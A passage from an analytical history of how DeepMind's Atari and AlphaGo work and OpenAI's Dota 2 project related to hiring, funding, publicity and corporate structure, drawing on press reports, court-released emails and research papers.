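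Researchers who wanted a reputation of their own, though, would have got more from a paper than from a match. A paper lists its authors, who can take the credit with them to another employer, while press coverage of a match is mostly about the company, its leader and the machine. The labs usually gave researchers both. Still, some cared about the public seeing their work, and a few later left Google over chatbots it wouldn't release, though it had let them publish.

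DeepMind's spending gives a rough idea of how fast it hired around the time of the Go matches. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) reports that its "staff costs and other related costs" rose from £44.2 million in 2015 to £104.7 million in 2016, the year of the Lee Sedol match. eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2019) reports that these costs reached £200 million in 2017 and about £400 million in 2018. Hassabis said in late 2017 that DeepMind had doubled its staff to 700 in a year.

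DeepMind's costs were already growing quickly before AlphaGo's match in March 2016. They rose by 137% that year, and some of the year's hiring must have come before the match. They then rose by 91% in 2017 and 99% in 2018. These growth rates don't show that the match caused a rush of recruits, but they don't rule it out either. Doubling a large lab is harder than doubling a small one, so AlphaGo may have helped DeepMind keep up the pace.

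The figures also depend on how much Google's parent company, Alphabet, was willing to spend. Lanxon (2019) reports in *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* that DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018 on revenue of about £103 million, and owed Alphabet £883 million. However many people wanted to work there, DeepMind could hire only those Alphabet would pay for. If Alphabet paid for more researchers because of AlphaGo, then AlphaGo increased hiring by bringing in money rather than applicants.

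It is also hard to work out individual pay from the accounts. eFinancialCareers divided the 2018 costs by the 838 employees it found on LinkedIn the following year and got about £478,000 each. That overstates salaries, because the same line in the accounts includes travel, office hardware and software. The total was £468 million in 2019, and DeepMind had around 1,000 employees when The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020) reported it. The total rose to £969 million in 2021 and fell to £595 million in 2022, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023). Other Alphabet companies employed the staff and charged DeepMind for the cost, which included stock, so the fall doesn't mean that DeepMind cut a third of its staff.

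Company accounts and tax returns don't show whether the matches produced hires. Useful evidence would include the number and quality of applications in the weeks before and after each match, preferably alongside figures from a similar lab that hadn't staged any, and what new employees said had attracted them. Without that evidence, the case for the matches as a hiring tool rests on what the founders wanted in 2015 and 2016 and on the reasonable guess that fame brings in applicants.

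By the time of the first Dota match, even OpenAI's leaders were giving serious attention to computing as well as hiring. Sutskever wrote in his July 2017 letter that the lab was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", but he emphasized hardware more, and he expected the size of OpenAI's results and its need for funding to grow together. According to ProPublica's figures, salaries made up 59% of the nonprofit's spending in 2016, 51% in 2017 and 26% in 2018. Salary spending fell slightly in 2018 while total spending rose by 80%. ProPublica's summary doesn't break down the rest, but computing is the most likely reason for the increase, and a lab can't reduce that expense by appealing to its mission, as it can with salaries.

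## What did DeepMind gain from Atari and Go?

DeepMind's founders wanted Google to fund them without controlling them. Atari and Go probably helped them get the funding, though the published Atari result may have mattered less to the sale than its timing suggests.

### Atari and the sale to Google

Hassabis got some of his first funding through a public event. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, published in The Economist's magazine *1843* in March 2019, describes a talk that Hassabis gave at a futurist conference near San Francisco in August 2010. The talk was DeepMind's first public appearance, but Hassabis really wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel later contributed £1.4 million of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised.

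DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an old home console, from the raw pixels on the screen. The researchers used the same design for every game, and the program got better results than any earlier one on six of the seven.

The program used a neural network to estimate, from the last few frames, how many points it would go on to score after each possible joystick move. It usually chose the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally chose a random one so that it would find new tactics.

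Suppose the network estimates that moving left is worth 4 points. The program moves left, scores 1 point, and the network now estimates that the best next move is worth 5. If future points count for 90% of their value, moving left was apparently worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 points, so training raises the estimate slightly, from 4 towards 5.5. Over millions of moves, these corrections raise the estimates for early moves that lead to points only later. The program also stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, so it didn't learn only from its most recent moves.

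DeepMind's Atari program beat earlier programs on six games, but it beat a human expert on only three. People sometimes overstate this result. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits the researchers with human-level play on six games. Hassabis often cites Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy a wall of blocks. The program discovered that it could send the ball behind the wall, where the rebounds would destroy many blocks at once. Hodson points out that the program would have failed if someone had moved the bat up even slightly.

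Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a month after DeepMind published its Atari paper. Hodson reports that Hassabis had already spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, so the paper can't have started the talks. Google could have seen the Atari player privately before the paper came out, and a private demonstration might well have been enough for a buyer.

Google has never disclosed what it paid for DeepMind. Hodson puts the price at $600 million. Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, gives £400 million, about $660 million at the time. Three people familiar with the deal told Reuters the price was about $650 million, for its November 2025 report on Hassabis.

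According to Hodson, Hassabis didn't need to sell DeepMind. It had plenty of cash, and he had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. But he told Whipple that he had never wanted to run a listed company, with its earnings calls and quarterly targets. With Google, he said, he could be "behind the scenes and get on with my science", though he spent a good part of the next few years in front of cameras.

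The founders asked for safety conditions. Hodson's source, a person familiar with the transaction, said the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase. It gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind built. Another source said all three founders sat on the board, whose membership was secret. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so this description of its terms relies on anonymous sources.

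Hodson describes an agreement about who would control AGI once it existed. He mentions no terms covering what DeepMind could show the public before then. A founder who mainly feared that a corporation would misuse AGI would want a contract like this. Someone more worried about a race would presumably also want some limits on publicity.

### How AlphaGo worked

Hodson reports that in the summer of 1997, shortly after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. Hassabis had been one of the strongest chess players of his age in the world before he gave up the game. When a successor to AlphaGo became the strongest chess player ever, he joked to Whipple that he was now "world champion by proxy". So some of his motive for AlphaGo was older than DeepMind, and he would probably have wanted to build it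 even if DeepMind had never needed to impress Google.

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) explains how AlphaGo narrowed the search. AlphaGo's policy network picked out promising moves. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it predicted an expert's next move 57% of the time. A second network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. They trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that a stronger version of the policy network had played against itself. In a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a tree search, which followed promising moves, then promising replies, and so on. It scored each new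 position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast playout to the end of the game. For example, if the network gave Black a 60% chance and Black won the playout, the position counted as 80% for Black. AlphaGo used these scores to update its ratings of the moves that led there, spent more time on the moves with better ratings, and played the one it had explored most.

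The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs. The strongest version ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. A start-up could have written the same program but would have struggled to pay for that much hardware.

### From a private match to a televised one

AlphaGo beat its first professional opponent, the European champion Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, behind closed doors at DeepMind's London office. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board before, and Silver and colleagues note that people had thought this was at least a decade away. DeepMind kept the result quiet until late January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper.

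This delay is the clearest case of secrecy in the Go project, but it has an ordinary explanation, which is that *Nature* asks its authors not to publicize results before publication. Waiting also let DeepMind announce the win, the paper and the coming match with Lee Sedol together. Facebook was building its own Go program, so silence may have had some competitive value too, though there is no evidence that this was the reason for the delay.

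The secret can't have been very well kept among researchers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the paper, had worked on AlphaGo at Google and was running research at OpenAI by January 2016.

According to Hodson, 280 million people watched the Lee Sedol match in Seoul that March. Viewing figures for events carried by many broadcasters and websites are rough, but the audience was certainly enormous for computer science. AlphaGo won 4–1. Lee won the fourth game with a move that Go fans called the Touch of God, which the London Review of Books (2016) described as probably the most talked-about move in the game's history. His win may have made the match better publicity, because viewers could talk about a human hero as well as a machine.

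Hassabis had promised the winner $1 million to attract interest in the match. A person familiar with the finances told Reuters that he hadn't got Google's approval first and that Alphabet's finance staff had to scramble to send the money, which eventually went to charities. If that is true, promoting the match was at least partly DeepMind's own initiative, not just an order from Google's marketing department. The prize was also cheap, at less than 1% of what DeepMind spent on staff that year.

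The documentary *AlphaGo* premiered at the Tribeca Film Festival in New York in April 2017. A month later, an improved version of the program beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. The Chinese authorities stopped domestic websites from streaming the games live, so the match reached fewer people in China than Google must have hoped. In July, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, though people dispute how much AlphaGo influenced it.

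Outsiders have since questioned how even the conditions of such matches were, but that made little difference to their value as publicity.

### What the publicity was worth at Google

Google got some direct advertising out of AlphaGo. In May 2016 it revealed that it had designed its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit, and said that AlphaGo had run on these chips against Lee. A year later, less than a week before the first game in Wuzhen, it announced that cloud customers would be able to rent a newer version. Most people can't judge a chip by its specifications, but they can understand that it helped beat a Go champion. How much business this brought in is unclear. Google had been developing the chips for its own use anyway, and companies choosing a cloud provider care more about prices and reliability.

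DeepMind needed goodwill because it earned almost nothing from outsiders. Hodson reports that DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017 and lost £282 million. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, had already turned her attention to other loss-making subsidiaries, including a broadband business that Alphabet put on hold. AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated" too.

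Hodson argues that DeepMind's careful unveiling of its advances was partly a way of "managing up", or reminding Alphabet's leaders how much the lab did for their reputation. He says favourable publicity gave DeepMind leverage that it had to keep replenishing. This is the most direct claim about what the matches were for, and it fits DeepMind's finances well. But Hassabis refused to be interviewed, most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous, and he doesn't quote anyone at DeepMind describing such a plan.

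The closest thing to direct testimony about why DeepMind sought publicity comes from a Google employee who was discussing data-centre cooling, not Atari or Go. In 2016 DeepMind announced that its software cut the energy used for cooling Google's data centres by up to 40%. Some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown, since Google already used algorithms for this. The employee said that DeepMind's people wanted to "have some PR so they can claim some value added within Alphabet". That is one unfriendly colleague's opinion, and it concerns a practical product, for which claimed savings would obviously appeal to a parent company.

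AlphaGo's effect on DeepMind's budget is harder to show, because the budget was already growing quickly before the Seoul match. DeepMind also had a powerful supporter in Larry Page, who ran Alphabet and had said early in his career that he built Google to found an AI company. While Page was in charge, DeepMind would probably have kept much of its funding even without a victory at Go. The publicity was more like insurance in case someone less sympathetic later questioned the spending.

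Reuters quoted a person who had done business with DeepMind as saying that it "produced exquisite toys", and that mastering Go might mean a lot or might mean nothing. In Seoul, Hassabis told The Verge that DeepMind was interested in games only as an efficient way to test its algorithms (quoted in Groden, 2016, *Google’s Artificial Intelligence Project May Start Playing Video Games*). That is a good reason to build a Go program, but it doesn't explain why the match against Lee was public, since DeepMind could have tested AlphaGo against him in private, as it had against Fan Hui.

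### The attempt to leave Google

The founders wanted independence from Google as well as money. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time there told Reuters that he and his co-founders tried to isolate DeepMind from corporate interference after the sale. When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as the self-driving car unit Waymo later did. Executives including Porat opposed this, arguing that AI was too strategic to spin off and that DeepMind's only customer was Google.

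Hassabis was still seeking independence from Google the year after the Seoul match. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, he and other leaders said they planned to break away, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. People aware of the plan said he looked for more ways for DeepMind to make its mark, to help the plan succeed. This is better evidence than Hodson's that Hassabis wanted impressive results as a bargaining tool, since it comes from people who knew about the effort. But it concerns what DeepMind should do after AlphaGo, including its later work in science, and doesn't show why he agreed to the match with Lee.

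Fame gave DeepMind some bargaining power with Google by helping to keep staff loyal to the lab. Hodson reports that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, which would rather let them work with some independence than lose them to Facebook or Apple. If Google had pushed too hard, it might have lost the people it had paid for.

But fame also made DeepMind harder for Alphabet to give up. Alphabet's executives had refused a spin-off because AI was strategic, and every famous victory made AI look more strategic. An unknown unit might have been much easier to release, so AlphaGo may have strengthened the case against the independence that Hassabis wanted.

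DeepMind never became independent, but it had a good deal of freedom in practice. As late as 2019, Hodson wrote that Google had not interfered much. The exception was DeepMind's health division. Google announced in November 2018 that it was taking over the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. The division had agreements with four large hospital groups but no televised success, and Google absorbed it without much difficulty.

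After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He had more power inside Google than ever, but he was now running its AI products, when he had sold DeepMind to Google to do pure research. In August 2026 he gave up day-to-day control to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports. *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared DeepMind was losing its separation from Google. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

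### Did the founders worry about a race?

The founders worried about AI. Legg said in a 2011 interview that it was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered virus. In 2013, the founders used some of their bargaining power to ask for the Ethics Board rather than a higher price.

No public document shows Hassabis, Legg or Suleyman discussing whether the Atari paper or the Go matches would speed up a race, or holding anything back for that reason. They may have discussed it privately, but their public actions give little sign of it. *Nature* published AlphaGo's method six weeks before the Seoul match, in enough detail for rivals to learn a great deal. In 2017 DeepMind published a simpler and stronger method that needed no human games, and by May 2018 Facebook had built its own version and released it for free. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo's code, but most companies would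 withhold code like that for commercial reasons.

DeepMind did control what its researchers said. Some of them complained to Hodson about the layers of internal approval they needed before submitting a paper. According to Hodson, DeepMind wanted to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI. This is a kind of caution, but a lab afraid of a race would worry about what its competitors learned from a paper, and a frightened public might even slow a race down.

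Perhaps Hassabis didn't expect a race, and so saw little reason to hide DeepMind's progress from rivals. A 2026 podcast from The Economist presents him as swept into a commercial and geopolitical contest he had never expected. Its guest was the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an event at which Hassabis recalled knowing that by hiring in London DeepMind would have "the field to ourselves" for four or five years.

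This explanation works better for Atari than for Go. By the time of the Seoul match, OpenAI had existed for three months, and DeepMind had apparently thought it enough of a threat to plan counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. Hassabis also gave this account after the race had begun, and it flatters him. Mallaby, who also spoke to about a hundred people around Hassabis, says he has good values and is motivated mainly by scientific discovery. Mallaby may well be right, but someone with good values can still misjudge how competitors will react to a televised victory.

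Alternatively, Hassabis may have expected competitors and thought the answer was to stay ahead of them. One person familiar with his views told Reuters that he shrugged off early rivals and told staff DeepMind's technology was superior. Some who know him said he wanted to go it alone because he believed he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. Someone who believes that will worry more about losing a race than starting one, and may think a famous victory helps safety if it brings his lab more money and better researchers.

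Around 2019, Hassabis had a chance to make a race less likely. Over dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together. Four people familiar with the offer described it to Reuters and said OpenAI wanted to make sure neither lab cut corners on safety. Hassabis turned it down, preferring to let DeepMind carry on by itself. He may have had sensible reasons, since OpenAI was then raising money from investors and he had no particular grounds to trust it.

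## What was OpenAI's Dota 2 project for?

OpenAI had no parent company like Alphabet to fund it, so its leaders had to look for money while they did their research. From 2017 to 2019, their best-known project was a program that played the video game Dota 2. Over the same period, they turned OpenAI from a nonprofit funded by donations into a company that could accept a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft.

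Perhaps the Dota research showed OpenAI how much computing it needed, and the cost forced it to change its structure. Or perhaps OpenAI staged the matches mainly as publicity to raise money.

### The game and the training

In Dota 2, a game made by the American company Valve, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls a character called a hero and gathers gold to make it stronger. Players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings. From 2013 to 2019, an average of between 500,000 and a million people were playing at any given time, so a lab that beat the best players could count on an audience.

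*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) explains what made the game hard for a program. OpenAI's program made roughly 20,000 decisions in a game of around 45 minutes, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. It typically had at least 8,000 actions to choose from each time, while a Go player has about 250. The final version, OpenAI Five, consisted of five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. The copies received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game rather than images of the screen, and the researchers tried to limit these numbers to information a human player could have found out.

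The network learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Early in training, it could learn little from a reward that came only at the end of a game, so the researchers also rewarded it for smaller things, such as gathering resources. They then subtracted the other team's rewards, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense.

The network also had to be trained to give weight to rewards in the fairly distant future. In the Atari example in the last section, future points kept 90% of their value with each step. OpenAI Five took a step every 0.133 seconds, so at that rate a reward three seconds away would have lost more than nine-tenths of its value. Berner and colleagues trained one version at a rate of 99.93%. They measured a program's horizon, or how far ahead it takes rewards into account, by dividing the length of a step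 by one minus this rate, which gives about three minutes here. The program got better when they raised the rate to extend the horizon to 6 to 12 minutes.

The researchers mostly used existing methods with far more computing power, and didn't need a fundamentally new one. At the peak, 1,536 graphics chips updated the network while other machines played the games it learned from. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. When Valve changed the game or the researchers changed the network, the researchers carried over what the old network had learned. They did this more than twenty times because training from scratch each time would have cost too much. OpenAI Five could still play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and lost some matches along the way, which affects how impressive its eventual win was.

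### Cheap computing and what Microsoft wanted for it

OpenAI rented computing power at a steep discount from companies that hoped for publicity in return. The first was Amazon, which sold it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 that GeekWire found in the court filings. Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about the terms, "especially on marketing commits". Microsoft was keen to take over, citing in its slides a "halo effect" for its cloud service, Azure, and a chance to attract new developers.

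In September 2016 Altman sent Musk Microsoft's proposed terms, which appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years for computing with a list price of $60 million. In return for the discount, it would "evangelize" Azure as its preferred cloud, and Altman would announce the partnership at a Microsoft event alongside Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

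Musk replied that this made him "feel nauseous". He was happy for people to know that Microsoft was donating computing, but he didn't want OpenAI to promote its products. Altman said Microsoft had already agreed to drop that part. When Microsoft offered the discount without conditions, Musk wrote that it would be worth far more than $50 million "not to seem like Microsoft's marketing bitch".

In 2016 OpenAI's leaders turned down an explicit offer of computing in exchange for publicity, though they still announced the partnership that November. Musk seems to have valued OpenAI's appearance of independence more than a large discount, which suggests that he wasn't only after money.

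By June 2017 Musk was more willing to trade. OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with the latest graphics chips for Dota, and he phoned Nadella to ask for them. He told his colleagues afterwards that this would be "a major opportunity for Microsoft to promote Azure", as GeekWire reports. In a court filing in the later lawsuit, Musk's lawyers wrote that Nadella agreed, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* But Musk was more cautious in his own email after the call, writing that Nadella would discuss it with his team and that there was "a good chance they will do it".

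### The summer of 2017

OpenAI wanted so many more computers because its researchers had changed their minds about how to use them. In his June update to Musk, Sutskever explained that a large cluster used to let a lab run many experiments at once, which wasn't a great advantage, but now a lab could combine hundreds of chips to run a single experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. He thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. Without ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two, he wrote, OpenAI couldn't finish its projects "even in theory". Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing wasn't a constraint.

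Sutskever's letter of 12 July, which he called "The business of building AGI", is the closest thing to a plan that connects results with money. He listed four things that OpenAI needed to be in this business. The first was to "have the best AI results each year". Dota and the Rubik's cube were his examples for 2017, and he expected the next year's projects to be "even more extreme". The other three were more chips, more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", all of which would eventually require a lot of capital. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, against OpenAI's 600. He asked for 5,000, the number he believed DeepMind had rented from Brain for AlphaGo.

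Sutskever wrote that funding needs would rise "lockstep with increased magnitude of results", which probably just means that bigger results cost more. He never mentions an audience, so he probably wasn't describing a plan to stage impressive matches and then collect money from investors. Still, a funder such as Musk would have got the impression from the letter that more money bought more impressive results.

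The 5,000 chips would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run for a year. Sutskever's figure of "less than $10B" was for the hardware to build AGI, and was far more than Dota alone required.

Brockman and Musk met the next day, and Brockman texted Zilis a summary, which OpenAI later published. OpenAI's default plan had been to announce before The International, the game's annual championship, that the bot had beaten the best one-on-one player, and then let people play it at a terminal during the event. Musk suggested a match against the best player from the winning team, which Brockman thought was a better idea.

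This change is good evidence that OpenAI was thinking about publicity. A terminal would give the researchers hundreds of opponents with different tactics instead of the single opponent they would get on stage. They already knew that variety mattered, since Sutskever had reported the day before that people could exploit the bot by "playing weirdly". But a match against a star makes much better television. In the end, people at the championship also got to play the bot.

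At the same meeting, they discussed merging with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips, which led to the question of OpenAI's structure. Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any more, and Brockman told Zilis that he and Sutskever agreed. They didn't settle the matter that day, but a week later Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among OpenAI's coming tasks. On 21 July Brockman wrote that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and in 2018 become a for-profit company doing research and hardware.

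On 11 August, OpenAI's bot beat Danil Ishutin, a famous professional known as Dendi, in two games. *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer* (Morris, 2017) quotes Musk's post calling the game "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go". Musk's comparison applied to the full game, which has ten heroes, but Ishutin had played a simplified version with two.

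Musk sent his "triggering event" email the same night, at 9.17 pm. He and Brockman had agreed three weeks earlier that OpenAI would probably have to change its structure, so the win probably prompted a step they already had in mind, although the email sounds as if the win gave Musk the idea. Perhaps he thought investors would be easier to persuade that week, or took the result as proof that self-play worked and OpenAI should now spend heavily on it. He didn't explain, and OpenAI blacked out the beginning of the email when it published it.

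The talks that followed were mostly about control. When Brockman and Sutskever discussed their concerns with Zilis at the end of August, they wanted to start by raising much more than $100 million, because they thought a data centre alone would cost that much. Dota doesn't appear in her notes. On 20 September the two men told Musk and Altman that they couldn't accept a structure that might give Musk absolute control of AGI. They also admitted that the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" had been driving their decisions, so money for themselves was at least one of their motives that summer. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over and that he wouldn't fund OpenAI until they committed to staying.

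### What Microsoft thought of the project

Nadella emailed congratulations on the day of the match. Musk replied that he would "make sure people know about Microsoft's help". He had refused to make roughly the same promise a year earlier.

Later that month Altman asked Nadella for a "big partnership" on the five-a-side version. He wanted computing worth about $300 million at list prices, five times as much as in the 2016 deal, and said OpenAI could find some of the money "but not that much". He thought the result would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI".

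Microsoft's executives argued about this until January 2018. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* gives the fullest account of their emails, which came out at the trial. Brett Tanzer pointed out that Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million over three years on the 2016 deal, and that OpenAI would use up all its computing in half that time. Jason Zander, who worked on Azure, was willing to go ahead anyway if Microsoft could break even or regard the loss as "a marketing expense". He believed "the pop from someone like Sam and Elon" would help Azure. Then he saw the estimate for the new deal, a loss of about $150 million, and called it "a non-starter".

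Zander's emails show that at least one potential backer saw value in OpenAI's publicity, but much less than $150 million. They also mention that Microsoft's marketing staff didn't want to promote "machines beating humans" at all, and that the staff understood this to be Nadella's view.

Altman then made another offer, a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in which OpenAI would share its technology and intellectual property in return for more sponsorship of the Dota research. The Xbox team liked the idea but was unwilling to cover the extra $35–50 million of computing that OpenAI wanted.

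By January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, doubted that Microsoft had gained much "branding or marketing benefit". He thought OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a supplier of graphics chips like any other. He also worried that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI would go to Amazon and insult Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would then make a big discovery and share it with Amazon. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes Nadella complaining that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft.

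Nadella had also noticed that Musk was telling "everyone" that OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Scott and Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, didn't believe it. But if Nadella's account is right, Musk, who had spent years warning about AI, was telling some of the richest companies in the world that it was nearly here, which would have given them a strong reason to hurry if they had believed him.

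Two of the executives guessed at what OpenAI was trying to do. Shum wrote that Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions perhaps motivated by DeepMind". Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, had the feeling that the Dota work came from "a need to show how AI can crush humans", as part of Musk's effort to show people why they should be concerned about AI.

On the night of the match Musk also posted that people should be worried about AI safety and that AI was a much greater risk than North Korea, which gives Horvitz's reading some support. But in the private messages that the court and OpenAI have released, Musk discusses Dota in connection with computing, Azure and OpenAI's next step, and never as a way to frighten anybody. Horvitz had talked to Brockman rather than Musk, and presented his idea as an impression.

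Shum's guess has more evidence to support it. Musk had wanted a significant result in 2016 because he was afraid of DeepMind, and his post about the win compared Dota with chess and Go. Brockman's January 2018 tally of major demonstrations also compared OpenAI with DeepMind.

Horvitz had also tried to change the project by suggesting to Brockman that they work together on AI that extends human abilities instead of beating people. Brockman was friendly, but Horvitz didn't sense much interest. If OpenAI had cared only about Microsoft's money, it could easily have agreed, since Microsoft's marketing staff disliked human-against-machine contests.

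Microsoft turned the deal down, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. Berner and colleagues confirm that OpenAI Five trained on Google's cloud. OpenAI was soon paying Google, in addition to giving it the free help that Karpathy had worried about.

### From a nonprofit to a capped-profit company

OpenAI's leaders tried several ways of raising money after the talks with Musk failed. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed they could get hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. In January 2018 the leaders were considering an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold digital tokens to the public. They dropped the idea because OpenAI's safety staff had concerns and Musk thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

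In the same email in which he included "public demonstrations" in the software team's work, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could persuade "reputable people" that AGI might happen within ten years. He said these people had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He seems to have meant persuading them in private conversations, and he didn't credit the Dota win with persuading anyone, though it may have helped. He also still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit.

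By March 2018 Altman was considering letting four or five large companies invest, with their returns capped at 50 times their investment. In April he told Zilis that he hoped to start the first round within about six weeks. Her note to Musk about this also reported the staff's worry, prompted by the Dota bots, that AGI was closer than they had thought. Nothing in the released emails suggests that this worry made anyone reconsider playing Dota in public.

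OpenAI announced the capped-profit company on 11 March 2019. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid out $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board members could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

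That July, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so she doubted it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic", according to GeekWire.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Three months later, Microsoft announced that it was investing $1 billion in OpenAI.

### Did the research need the money, or did the money need the matches?

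The best evidence for the first reading is Sutskever's updates from June and July 2017, in which he repeatedly says that OpenAI needs more computing power. OpenAI gives the same explanation in the timeline it published in December 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit, and says that its progress on Dota led it to realise how much it would need. The lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody was after profit. But Sutskever was writing seven years earlier, and he clearly believed that self-play on a huge scale might lead to AGI.

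The researchers also ran an experiment that makes little sense as publicity, since it showed that their famous program was already out of date. A month after beating OG, when the public part of the project was over, they trained a second network from scratch to check how much time and computing they had saved by carrying over what each old network had learned. The new network used about a fifth as much computing as the original and won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions.

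"Forced" is too strong, though. OpenAI Five began training more than eight months before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about the next two years, even if it grew aggressively. Some investors may have paid in early, but OpenAI evidently did the Dota project without Microsoft's $300 million and mostly before its new structure was public. OpenAI's leaders changed the structure because of what they expected to need next, and Dota helped convince them that they would need it.

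Documents also support the view that the project was for publicity. Musk and Brockman chose a staged match over a terminal, Musk offered Microsoft a chance to promote Azure, and Altman asked for money within weeks of the win. In December 2018, Altman's plans for the next quarter included several robot-hand demonstrations and a last Dota tournament "for a large cash prize", after which OpenAI would call that line of research complete. Scheduling the end of a research programme around a public event suggests that the event was part of the purpose.

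Dota may also have brought OpenAI one large gift. PC Gamer reports that Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, gave OpenAI more than $20 million and was the only member of its informal advisory board in April 2018. His interest in OpenAI probably had something to do with its work on Dota, which is Valve's game, but the project itself may have attracted him rather than any match.

The second reading has more trouble with the order of events:

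| Step towards money | Most recent public Dota event |
|---|---|
| July 2017: the founders discuss becoming a for-profit | None |
| August 2017: Altman asks Microsoft for about $300 million of computing | The win over Ishutin, that month |
| March and April 2018: Altman plans to sell investments with a capped return | The same win, seven or eight months earlier |
| December 2018: Altman is working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft | Two defeats by professional teams, in August |
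| March 2019: OpenAI announces the capped-profit company and is discussing an investment of several billion dollars | The same two defeats |
| July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion | The win over OG, in April |

Only two of these steps came soon after a win, and Microsoft refused the first request. The second followed the OG match, but Altman had been working on a Microsoft deal since before then, and had told Musk in early March that a multi-billion-dollar investment was under discussion. The win may have helped Microsoft's leaders decide, but it can't have started the talks. This timing doesn't rule out publicity as a motive, because a match staged to raise money may not raise any.

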